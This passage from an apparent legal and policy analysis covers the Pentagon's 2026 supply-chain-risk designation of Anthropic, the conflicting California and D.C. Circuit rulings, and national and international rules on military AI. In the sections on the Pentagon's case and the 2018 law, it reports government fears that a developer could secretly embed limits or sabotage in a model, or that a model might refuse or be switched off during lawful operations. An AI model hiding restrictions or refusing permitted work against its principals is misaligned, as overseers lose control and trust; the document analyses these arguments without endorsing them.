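Hegseth also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of their other business. It is doubtful that the act goes that far, since making a company fill an order sooner is different from making it sell on terms it has never offered. The Pentagon chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide the question.

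Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in California, thought the threat badly undermined the government's case. Within a few days, Hegseth had gone from suggesting that Anthropic was essential to the country to calling it a danger. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier can be both essential and dangerous, because an army worries most about the suppliers it depends on. That reply is fair if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would withhold Claude, but not if it feared sabotage, because forcing a suspected saboteur to keep delivering software would be reckless.

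Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Taken literally, this barred military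 suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon prepared the paperwork for the designation afterwards. Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, is dated March 2. In it, he described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. Lin found that the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before that date. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

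Agencies started to comply within hours of Trump's post. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub[contractor]". The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also cut off or refused access. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

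### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is about control during combat. In a court declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its red lines. If drones are approaching a ship, an officer does not have time to call the company and may not be allowed to describe the attack to a civilian. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its use policy, and correctly noted that Michael was describing an offer to permit exceptions. Allowing exceptions by phone is less restrictive than a flat ban, but it would still have left a company deciding during combat what the military could do with its software.

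A second worry was that Anthropic's limits might be inside the model as well as in the contract. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of principles the company wrote, and Amodei has said this gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Before an operation, a commander can check the limits in a contract but cannot find out from the model's weights what it will refuse. Two of the three judges took this worry seriously at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

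This argument applies to every large language model. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model, and it was buying several others. The Pentagon therefore needed a reason specific to Anthropic, and it relied on its distrust of the company.

Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, used the talks for publicity, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. The government's lawyers argued that such a company might build its own moral and policy judgments into a future model without telling anyone. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a diary of the California hearing on July 30, also records this fear of hidden guardrails. The finding that Anthropic cannot access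 a deployed model doesn't resolve this concern, because a company could hide a limit in the model before delivery.

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might sabotage Claude, but it offered no evidence that its own tests of each new model would miss a deliberate change. It also did not report finding any tampering when it audited the Anthropic software it already had. The government's later conduct also suggests that it wasn't very worried. In April, after Anthropic announced a new model called Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model. Lin noted that the government did not explain why it would do this with a suspected saboteur.

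Distrust is easier to defend if it means doubt about how a supplier will behave under pressure. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". An officer planning an operation around Claude would want to know beforehand that no lawyer at Anthropic would object halfway through. That is a reason to choose a different supplier, but not obviously a reason to treat Anthropic as a security threat, and the two courts disagreed on this point.

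### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was unfit for the two uses. It did not believe the model could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it objected that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a plausible failure for software that carries out searches by itself. It also thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". In the Washington case, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT agreed in their *Unopposed Motion* (2026) that existing law was inadequate.

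A developer probably knows better than its customers where its model fails, so Anthropic's warning about weapons deserved attention, but that warning should weaken as models become more reliable. Its objection about surveillance law gets stronger as models improve, because a better model can follow more people at once. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The Pentagon could fairly object that this is a view about policy, not about how well Claude works.

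Anthropic denied that it wanted any say over military operations. Amodei wrote on February 26 that the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to restrict its technology "in an ad hoc manner". The limits were in writing and applied to whole categories of use, and the Pentagon had known about them for two years. This makes the charge that Anthropic sought a veto weaker than the telephone call would suggest, but it leaves open who decides when a use falls into one of the categories.

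Amodei's offer to help with a change of supplier is probably the strongest point in Anthropic's favor. A company trying to coerce the military would be unlikely to offer to help it leave. The Pentagon couldn't leave overnight because Claude was already in its systems, but the six months Hegseth allowed for the transition show that an ordinary, orderly departure was possible.

In the Washington case, outside groups filed more than a dozen briefs for Anthropic, and Thayer filed the only one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries and retired senior officers, former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, industry associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. The number of briefs is weak evidence of which side is right on the law, and the industry associations had an obvious interest in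 protecting contractors. The retired officers' support matters more, because the government was claiming to speak for military necessity.

### Two laws with similar names

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth's determination of March 3 relied on two statutes. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently and send challenges to different courts. Anthropic could challenge the designation under the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in an ordinary federal court. It did so in California on March 9, in a suit that also challenged Trump's order and Hegseth's post. It could challenge the designation under the newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

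Congress passed the older law after worrying in 2010 that global supply chains left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. It applies when an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it. Lin ruled on August 27, 2026, that these terms refer to covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company that states its terms openly is not subverting anything. She thought the Pentagon's reading had no limit, because if a supplier became an adversary by asking awkward questions and bargaining stubbornly, the secretary could apply the label to almost anyone he found difficult.

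Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps required by law. He had to determine that "less intrusive measures" would not be enough and explain to congressional committees which ones he had considered, but he sent them six identical letters without any such explanation. The most obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Lin found nothing in the record to show why that would not have worked. The government said in court that it also had to guard against Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Michael had not mentioned this in his memorandum, and ordinary purchasing rules already cover risky subcontractors.

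The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings and asked Lin to assume that he had not meant what he wrote. She declined, partly because he had never withdrawn the order and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by not renewing the contracts of companies that disobeyed. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The newer law, from 2018, is broader. It applies to "any person" who might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce" functions into it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it in order to spy on, "deny" or disrupt its use, or to manipulate how it works. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts, so "manipulate" must also involve ill intent. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument 2–1 on September 25. CCIA explains that Katsas, joined by Rao, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully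 arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, the law is about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

The majority said that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had already got in government users' way. It also described a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. This appears to refer to the executive's question to a software supplier, which Lin gave little weight because Anthropic took no further action. Such a small incident could support the exclusion in Washington because Katsas deferred to the Pentagon's judgment about risk much more than Lin had in California.

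The wording of the 2018 law gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the four verbs, and "any person" is plainly wider than "an adversary". But the majority's definitions also fit a great deal of ordinary software, such as programs that block use when a licence expires or when a user limit is reached. A lapsed licence would not be enough on its own, because the law also requires a finding that exclusion is necessary for national security. That safeguard is weaker, however, if courts defer to the official who makes the finding.

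Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She concluded from the text and legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". At the May hearing, Law & Crime reported, she had said that she could not see any evidence of maliciousness. In her view, the statute therefore did not authorise the exclusion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated a different kind of threat.

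The two rulings could both be right about the statutes. One law covers adversaries who subvert systems, and the other covers any person who manipulates them, so an openly stated contract term might fall under the second but not the first. The rulings' disagreement about the Constitution is harder to reconcile.

### Punishment for speech or for refusing a term

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the government had seriously harmed the company. They disagreed about why the government had acted.

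Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a post by the law professor Eugene Volokh, reproduces the majority's reasoning. Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January. It acted only after Anthropic finally refused the contract term, so Katsas concluded that the refusal must have been the cause. He did not admire the insults in Hegseth's post, such as "virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology", but found that its underlying complaint was about a contract.

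Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. The two limits had been in place since the relationship began, and during that time the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised its models. The private talks remained cordial. But by late February the dispute had become public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons that its risk level had risen.

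Neither inference is conclusive. The advocacy and the limits were both old, so neither explains the timing by itself. The Pentagon's demand for a final answer and Anthropic's decision to give that answer in public were both new, and they coincided on February 26. Separating their effects would require comparing Anthropic with a company that refused the same term in private. The government's lawyers told Lin that they would have judged such a company to be just as risky, but nobody can check that claim.

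The government somewhat weakened its own argument when it said in a filing that summer that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin pointed out that, if so, accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have saved Anthropic. That makes it hard to maintain that the whole dispute was about a contract term. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

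The breadth of the measures also supports Lin. The military does not need to stop the Treasury from using Claude, or a boot maker from buying it, to get dependable software for its warships. Such orders look more like a warning to other companies. For Lin, this breadth decided which legal test applied. When the government acts as an employer or a buyer, courts give it more freedom by weighing its practical needs against the speaker's rights. She held that this more lenient test did not apply because the government was using its power over the whole economy, and that the government would have lost even under that test.

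The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, which is far easier to see as a purchasing decision. The courts therefore disagreed partly because they were judging different measures. They also assigned the burden of proof differently, which matters when the evidence about motive is this mixed, because the side with the burden will often lose. Once Anthropic had shown Lin that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

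The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin held that the government must normally warn a company and hear its reply before labelling it a security risk. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's own August 18 ruling about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit found it was enough that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly after excluding it and then let it respond. The 2018 law permits delayed notice when a security interest is urgent.

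A few days' warning seems unlikely to have done any harm. Hegseth threatened Amodei with the designation in person on February 24 and announced it publicly on February 27. The threat gave Anthropic some warning, but the company knew only that the Pentagon disliked its terms. It did not see Michael's memorandum until after it had sued. Michael's main fear in the memorandum was that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, a mistake Anthropic could have corrected in an afternoon.

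### The state of the appeals

Lin first blocked the government's measures on March 26, in a temporary order that left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, but did not ask for emergency relief. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, report that Lin's final judgment in August vacated the designation under the older law. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government was expected to fight that ruling too.

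In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while it considered the case, so the exclusion has stayed in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also objects to the lack of advance notice and points to the conflict with Lin's decision. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians filed in support.

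Courts grant few such petitions, but this one has a better chance than most. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) counted three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, and expected the court to take this case. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. Even if the full court agrees to hear the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out in the meantime unless the judges order otherwise.

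### How far a government may go

Under both rulings, a government may turn down a supplier because it dislikes the supplier's terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not oblige it to continue a contract it thought dangerous. Anthropic never claimed otherwise. A use policy therefore cannot make a military keep buying, and a developer that insists on a limit has to be prepared to lose the contract. Nobody in court defended Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, so a government that wants to punish a supplier's unrelated customers will need a better legal basis than he had.

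The dispute is over restrictions that go further than declining to buy Claude but stop short of a general boycott. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can also forbid its contractors to put Claude into anything they build for its information systems, even if they want to keep using it and even if the task has nothing to do with weapons or surveillance. Contractors can presumably still use Claude for their own email. Such a ban is much worse for a developer than losing one contract, because many of its military users come through other companies' products.

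Lin's reading of the older law protects developers less than it seems to, because an official who wants to exclude a supplier over its terms can use the 2018 law instead. The heads of other agencies can use that law too. Every challenge under it goes to the D.C. Circuit, so the majority's definition will apply unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. Lin's First Amendment ruling matters more, because the Constitution applies whichever statute the government uses.

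A developer planning to refuse a term would find conflicting guidance in the California and Washington cases on whether to do so publicly. In California, Anthropic had a claim because it had argued its position in public. In Washington, the refusal was enough to justify the exclusion, whether or not Anthropic spoke publicly.

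## What national laws and international texts already say

The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's two limits because they were only contract terms. A statute or treaty with the same content would have been much harder to refuse. To support a military clause, a public rule would have to address AI developers or their use policies, apply to armed forces, and be legally binding. Most existing rules meet at most two of these conditions.

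### The EU and China

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation for regulators, including "the acceptable use policies applicable". They must give the same information to businesses that build the model into their own products. These requirements took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

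The EU AI Act requires developers only to disclose their use policies. On the Commission's standard form, they give a link to the policy or state that none exists, so a developer that deleted its weapons clause would only have to update its documentation. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

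The Act also excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of what kind of organisation carries out the work. A system sold to both banks and armies is still covered. If a European army bought a system like Claude Gov, the Act would presumably not apply to that system. But the exclusion refers to AI systems, while the documentation duty applies to the underlying model, so a developer with civilian customers in Europe would probably still have to show regulators its public use policy, from which they would learn little about the army's own terms.

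EU lawmakers justified the exclusion on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for regulating lethal force.

The EU AI Act supports surveillance clauses more than it supports weapons clauses. OpenAI's ban on "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" closely follows the wording of the Act, which forbids police from doing this except in a few listed situations, such as a search for a missing person. A police force that broke OpenAI's rule could therefore also be breaking the law, and a regulator could act even if OpenAI did nothing.

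The Act could also give some developers' terms legal force. Organisations that use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to follow the provider's instructions for use. These rules do not apply yet, and when they do, they will not cover systems that fall under the military exclusion. They still show that a legislature can make a supplier's written limits legally binding on the customer.

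China's 2023 rules for generative AI services come closer to requiring a use policy. A provider must sign a service agreement with its registered users and state publicly who the service is for and what they may use it for. When the provider acts against illegal use, it must follow both the law and that agreement, keep records, and report the matter to the authorities.

But the Chinese duty concerns illegal activity, and an army's work is seldom illegal under its own country's law. The rules also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. The researchers who built ChatBIT on Llama for Chinese military intelligence work did not offer it to the public, so the rules would not have applied to them.

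### Bills and orders in the United States

Congress came closest to legislating on autonomous weapons in its annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on June 10, 2026. The draft would write the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law. It would also require weapons to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would set up a repository of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

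The records would matter most for enforcing a use policy. But as the Arms Control Association describes the draft, its duties fall on the Pentagon, which would also hold the records. A developer would benefit only if an inspector or a congressional committee examined them and reported its findings. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons worked as expected, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds that year.

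The committee supported autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its text largely follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. Requiring human judgment therefore seems fairly uncontroversial in the committee, at least when worded this generally. Stricter proposals were less successful. The committee left out a ban on AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons, which was part of a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, and other Democrats had proposed more specific protections against domestic surveillance.

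The full House had passed its own version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on December 8 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). That bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones. Final defence bills often drop or reword one committee's proposals, and the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that Congress passes and the president signs.

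General AI safety bills have made less progress. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two of them, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On September 29, President Trump and leading AI executives instead signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety.

One American text, Trump's June memorandum NSPM-11, does meet all three conditions. It binds the national security agencies, covers military AI, and directly addresses the limits companies place on its use. But it works against a developer that wants to keep such limits, as does the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 supply-chain law.

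### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed on the first day. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. It binds only the countries that ratify it, so signing alone doesn't commit the United States to carrying it out.

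A country that joins the treaty must make sure that its public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other private companies, it can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or deal with the risks in another suitable way. That might include requiring developers to have and enforce use policies, though the treaty doesn't mention such policies.

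The treaty does not cover national defence. Countries also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but they must still carry out those activities in line with international law, including human rights law. An intelligence agency that searches bulk location data could therefore be exempt from the AI treaty and still violate the right to privacy. A use policy that bans the search would then overlap with an older and more general legal duty.

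### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The law of war applies to every weapon regardless of its technology, so it already binds armies that use AI. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need additional rules. They have discussed this for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon.

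Most of the drafting has happened in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 18 version, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. It would therefore cover drones that a commander releases over an empty valley to destroy any armoured vehicles they find.

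The UN draft would have states limit the types of target such a weapon may attack, how long it operates, over what area and how many times it may engage. OpenAI's national security principles, published seven months later, contain the first three of these limits in nearly the same terms. It is unclear whether OpenAI had the UN draft in mind.

The December draft does not mention AI developers or their use policies, and it places its duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals. Two provisions could still affect companies. One would require designers and developers of autonomous weapons to take the prohibitions into account. The other would oblige states to take "all appropriate steps" to prevent and suppress violations of international law by persons under their jurisdiction. The draft leaves the choice of steps to each state, which could use criminal law or export controls, or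 possibly require certain terms in AI suppliers' contracts.

The definition also excludes most of what armies are known to do with language models, such as ranking targets for an officer to choose from. The draft does not cover surveillance, so even a strong treaty based on the draft would cover only one of the two uses that Anthropic refused.

The experts kept revising the text in 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thought the July version was good enough for treaty negotiations to begin. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC particularly valued a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Developers of large language models would find explainability difficult, since they often can't explain why a model gave a particular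 answer.

The ICRC also found two serious gaps in the July draft. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer limited autonomous weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them, but it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A tank's status doesn't change in this way, so a machine is less likely to misjudge it.

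The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held the following week, records governments' differing reactions. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, thought the result was monumental. Austria objected that a few delegations had forced major last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Under Russia's approach, armies would continue to write their own rules, as the Pentagon does with Directive 3000.09.

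### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from November 16, was to make the next decision. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had wanted to finish in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cited the 163 countries that voted on October 29 for a UN resolution as evidence of broad support for controls. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

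The CCW decides by consensus, however, so a single country can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the talks continued informally and in private. The United States proposed five more years of discussion about voluntary guidelines.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave way over the last night. On Friday afternoon the text still provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present seemed to understand. An instrument with binding and non-binding elements then replaced the protocol. At about two in the morning, the wording was to "negotiate, by consensus" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected that wording too. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions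 were gone.

The experts have a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

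The Swiss view has some merit, because the group's previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument, and it can now draft the instrument itself. But Russia and the United States can still veto a binding version in 2028, and nothing in the mandate gives them a new reason not to. Løvold concluded that states serious about the issue would have to pursue it outside the CCW. They could do that without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind the United States unless it joined, and most of these developers' military contracts are with the United States.

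According to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Meta has opened Llama to defence users in Britain, Japan and South Korea as well as the United States, so several governments allowed to use a leading developer's models for defence are also among those least willing to accept a treaty. New Zealand, which has the same permission from Meta, was one of the seven that pressed for a treaty.

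### Declarations and summits

States have found it easier to reach nonbinding agreements on military AI than binding ones. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and 58 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It applies to military AI generally, including autonomous weapons and systems that support decisions. Endorsing states should review new weapons for legality, test systems for well-defined uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

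The declaration also calls for development methods and documentation that a country's own defence personnel can audit. On a classified network, this would let the army see more of the developer's work but would not let the developer see any of the army's. The declaration does not address what should happen when a supplier's terms conflict with a commander's wishes.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Companies and researchers attend along with governments, but the outcome documents set principles for states and do not cover suppliers' contracts.

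Support for the summit texts on military AI has fallen. The United States and China both backed the first summit's call to action. China did not endorse the Seoul document, and neither country signed the one in A Coruña. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña signed. A voluntary text commits a country to little, so the refusal of the two largest military powers to sign one makes a stricter agreement look less likely.

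On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither promise specifically concerns military customers. An incident on a classified network might qualify as serious, but a developer can't share an alert about it if it isn't allowed to know what happened.

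Britain wants to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Human oversight could include weapons, but Britain had resisted binding rules on human oversight of weapons in Geneva nine days earlier, according to diplomats cited by Politico. The G20 includes Russia and the United States. The compact is still a proposal, and its effect on military contracts would depend on whether governments agreed to apply it to their own armed forces.

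### Where the rules leave a gap

| Rule | Does it address developers or use policies? | Does it cover military use? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, developers must document their use policies | Not systems used exclusively for it | Yes |
| China's 2023 rules | Yes, providers must act against illegal use | Not systems closed to the public | Yes |
| NSPM-11 | Yes, to stop companies from limiting use | Yes | Yes, US agencies |
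| Senate committee's defence bill | Its main duties fall on the Pentagon | Yes | Only if enacted |
| Council of Europe convention | Companies, but not use policies | No, it excludes national defence | Countries that ratify it |
| CCW talks | Not in the December 2025 draft | Autonomous weapons only | No, legal form undecided |
| US-led declaration and REAIM texts | No duties on use policies | Yes | No |
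| Paris Call | Yes, companies signed it | No specific promise | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed disclosure and independent checks | Undecided | Not yet agreed |

Most binding AI rules exclude military use, and most texts on military AI are non-binding and do not address developers. Part of the reason is that European lawmakers left lethal force to international law, and the diplomats in Geneva who work on that law write duties for states, because states have armies. Neither set of rules covers contracts between an army and its software supplier.

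NSPM-11 is the clear exception, and it pushes developers to give up their limits. A developer can still cite the law of war to support its military clause, but that law covers only part of what the clauses forbid. It does not prohibit every autonomous weapon or regulate peacetime domestic surveillance, and it gives a supplier no right to inspect what its customer has done.

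## Whether these clauses could support a treaty

If the Pentagon let an OpenAI model direct an autonomous weapon in breach of its February 2026 contract, OpenAI could complain, provided it found out. Even if the weapon hit German soldiers by mistake, Germany could not complain about the breach of contract. It could only argue that the attack violated the law of war or some other obligation that the United States owes to other countries. A promise to a software company is not such an obligation, but governments could build on that kind of promise in at least three ways.

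### When a state answers to other states

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state commits an international wrong when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations under international law. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as an accurate statement of the law. They cover what follows when a state breaks an obligation, while the obligations themselves come from treaties and custom.

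If the Pentagon breached the OpenAI contract, that would be conduct of the United States, because armed forces are an organ of the state and the articles cover even an organ's commercial dealings. But according to the Commission's commentary, a state's breach of a contract does not "as such entail a breach of international law". There must be something more, such as the state's courts denying justice to the other party. That exception mostly helps foreign companies, whose home governments can take up their cases. OpenAI is American, so no other government could take up its case against the United States.

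Permission under a contract or national law is no defence either. The Pentagon and a supplier may agree that American law allows a certain use, but if the resulting strike violates the law of war, the United States is responsible whatever software its officers used. The Wire's *Why Pentagon’s Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* applies the articles to military AI and concludes that they leave no formal "responsibility gap" at the state level.

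International law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as that of its home state. It makes exceptions when the law gives a company public powers, as with private prison guards, and when the state instructs, directs or controls what the company does. The standard for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice refused to hold the United States responsible for everything done by the contras, the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed and supported, because nobody had shown that the United States controlled the particular operations in which the rebels had allegedly committed abuses. Selling Claude to the Pentagon would therefore not make the United States responsible for Anthropic's decisions. The answer would be less clear for an OpenAI engineer who set up a targeting tool at a military headquarters on an officer's instructions.

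A state can also be responsible for failing to restrain private persons. The commentary gives the example of a crowd that seizes a foreign embassy, where the host state is responsible for failing to protect the building but not for the crowd's actions. In 1923 gunmen in Greece murdered members of an international commission marking the border with Albania. A panel of jurists advised that a state was responsible for such a crime only if it had neglected to take "all reasonable measures" to prevent it and catch the culprits. International lawyers call this standard due diligence, and it requires a state to make a reasonable effort but not to guarantee the result.

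Whether a country is responsible for harm caused by others depends heavily on what its government knew. After British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, Albania was held responsible because it had failed to warn them, even though another country had laid the mines. If an AI developer told its government that a user was seeking a pathogen to release abroad, and the government did nothing, the country attacked would have a much stronger case than if the developer had noticed nothing.

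### Five questions

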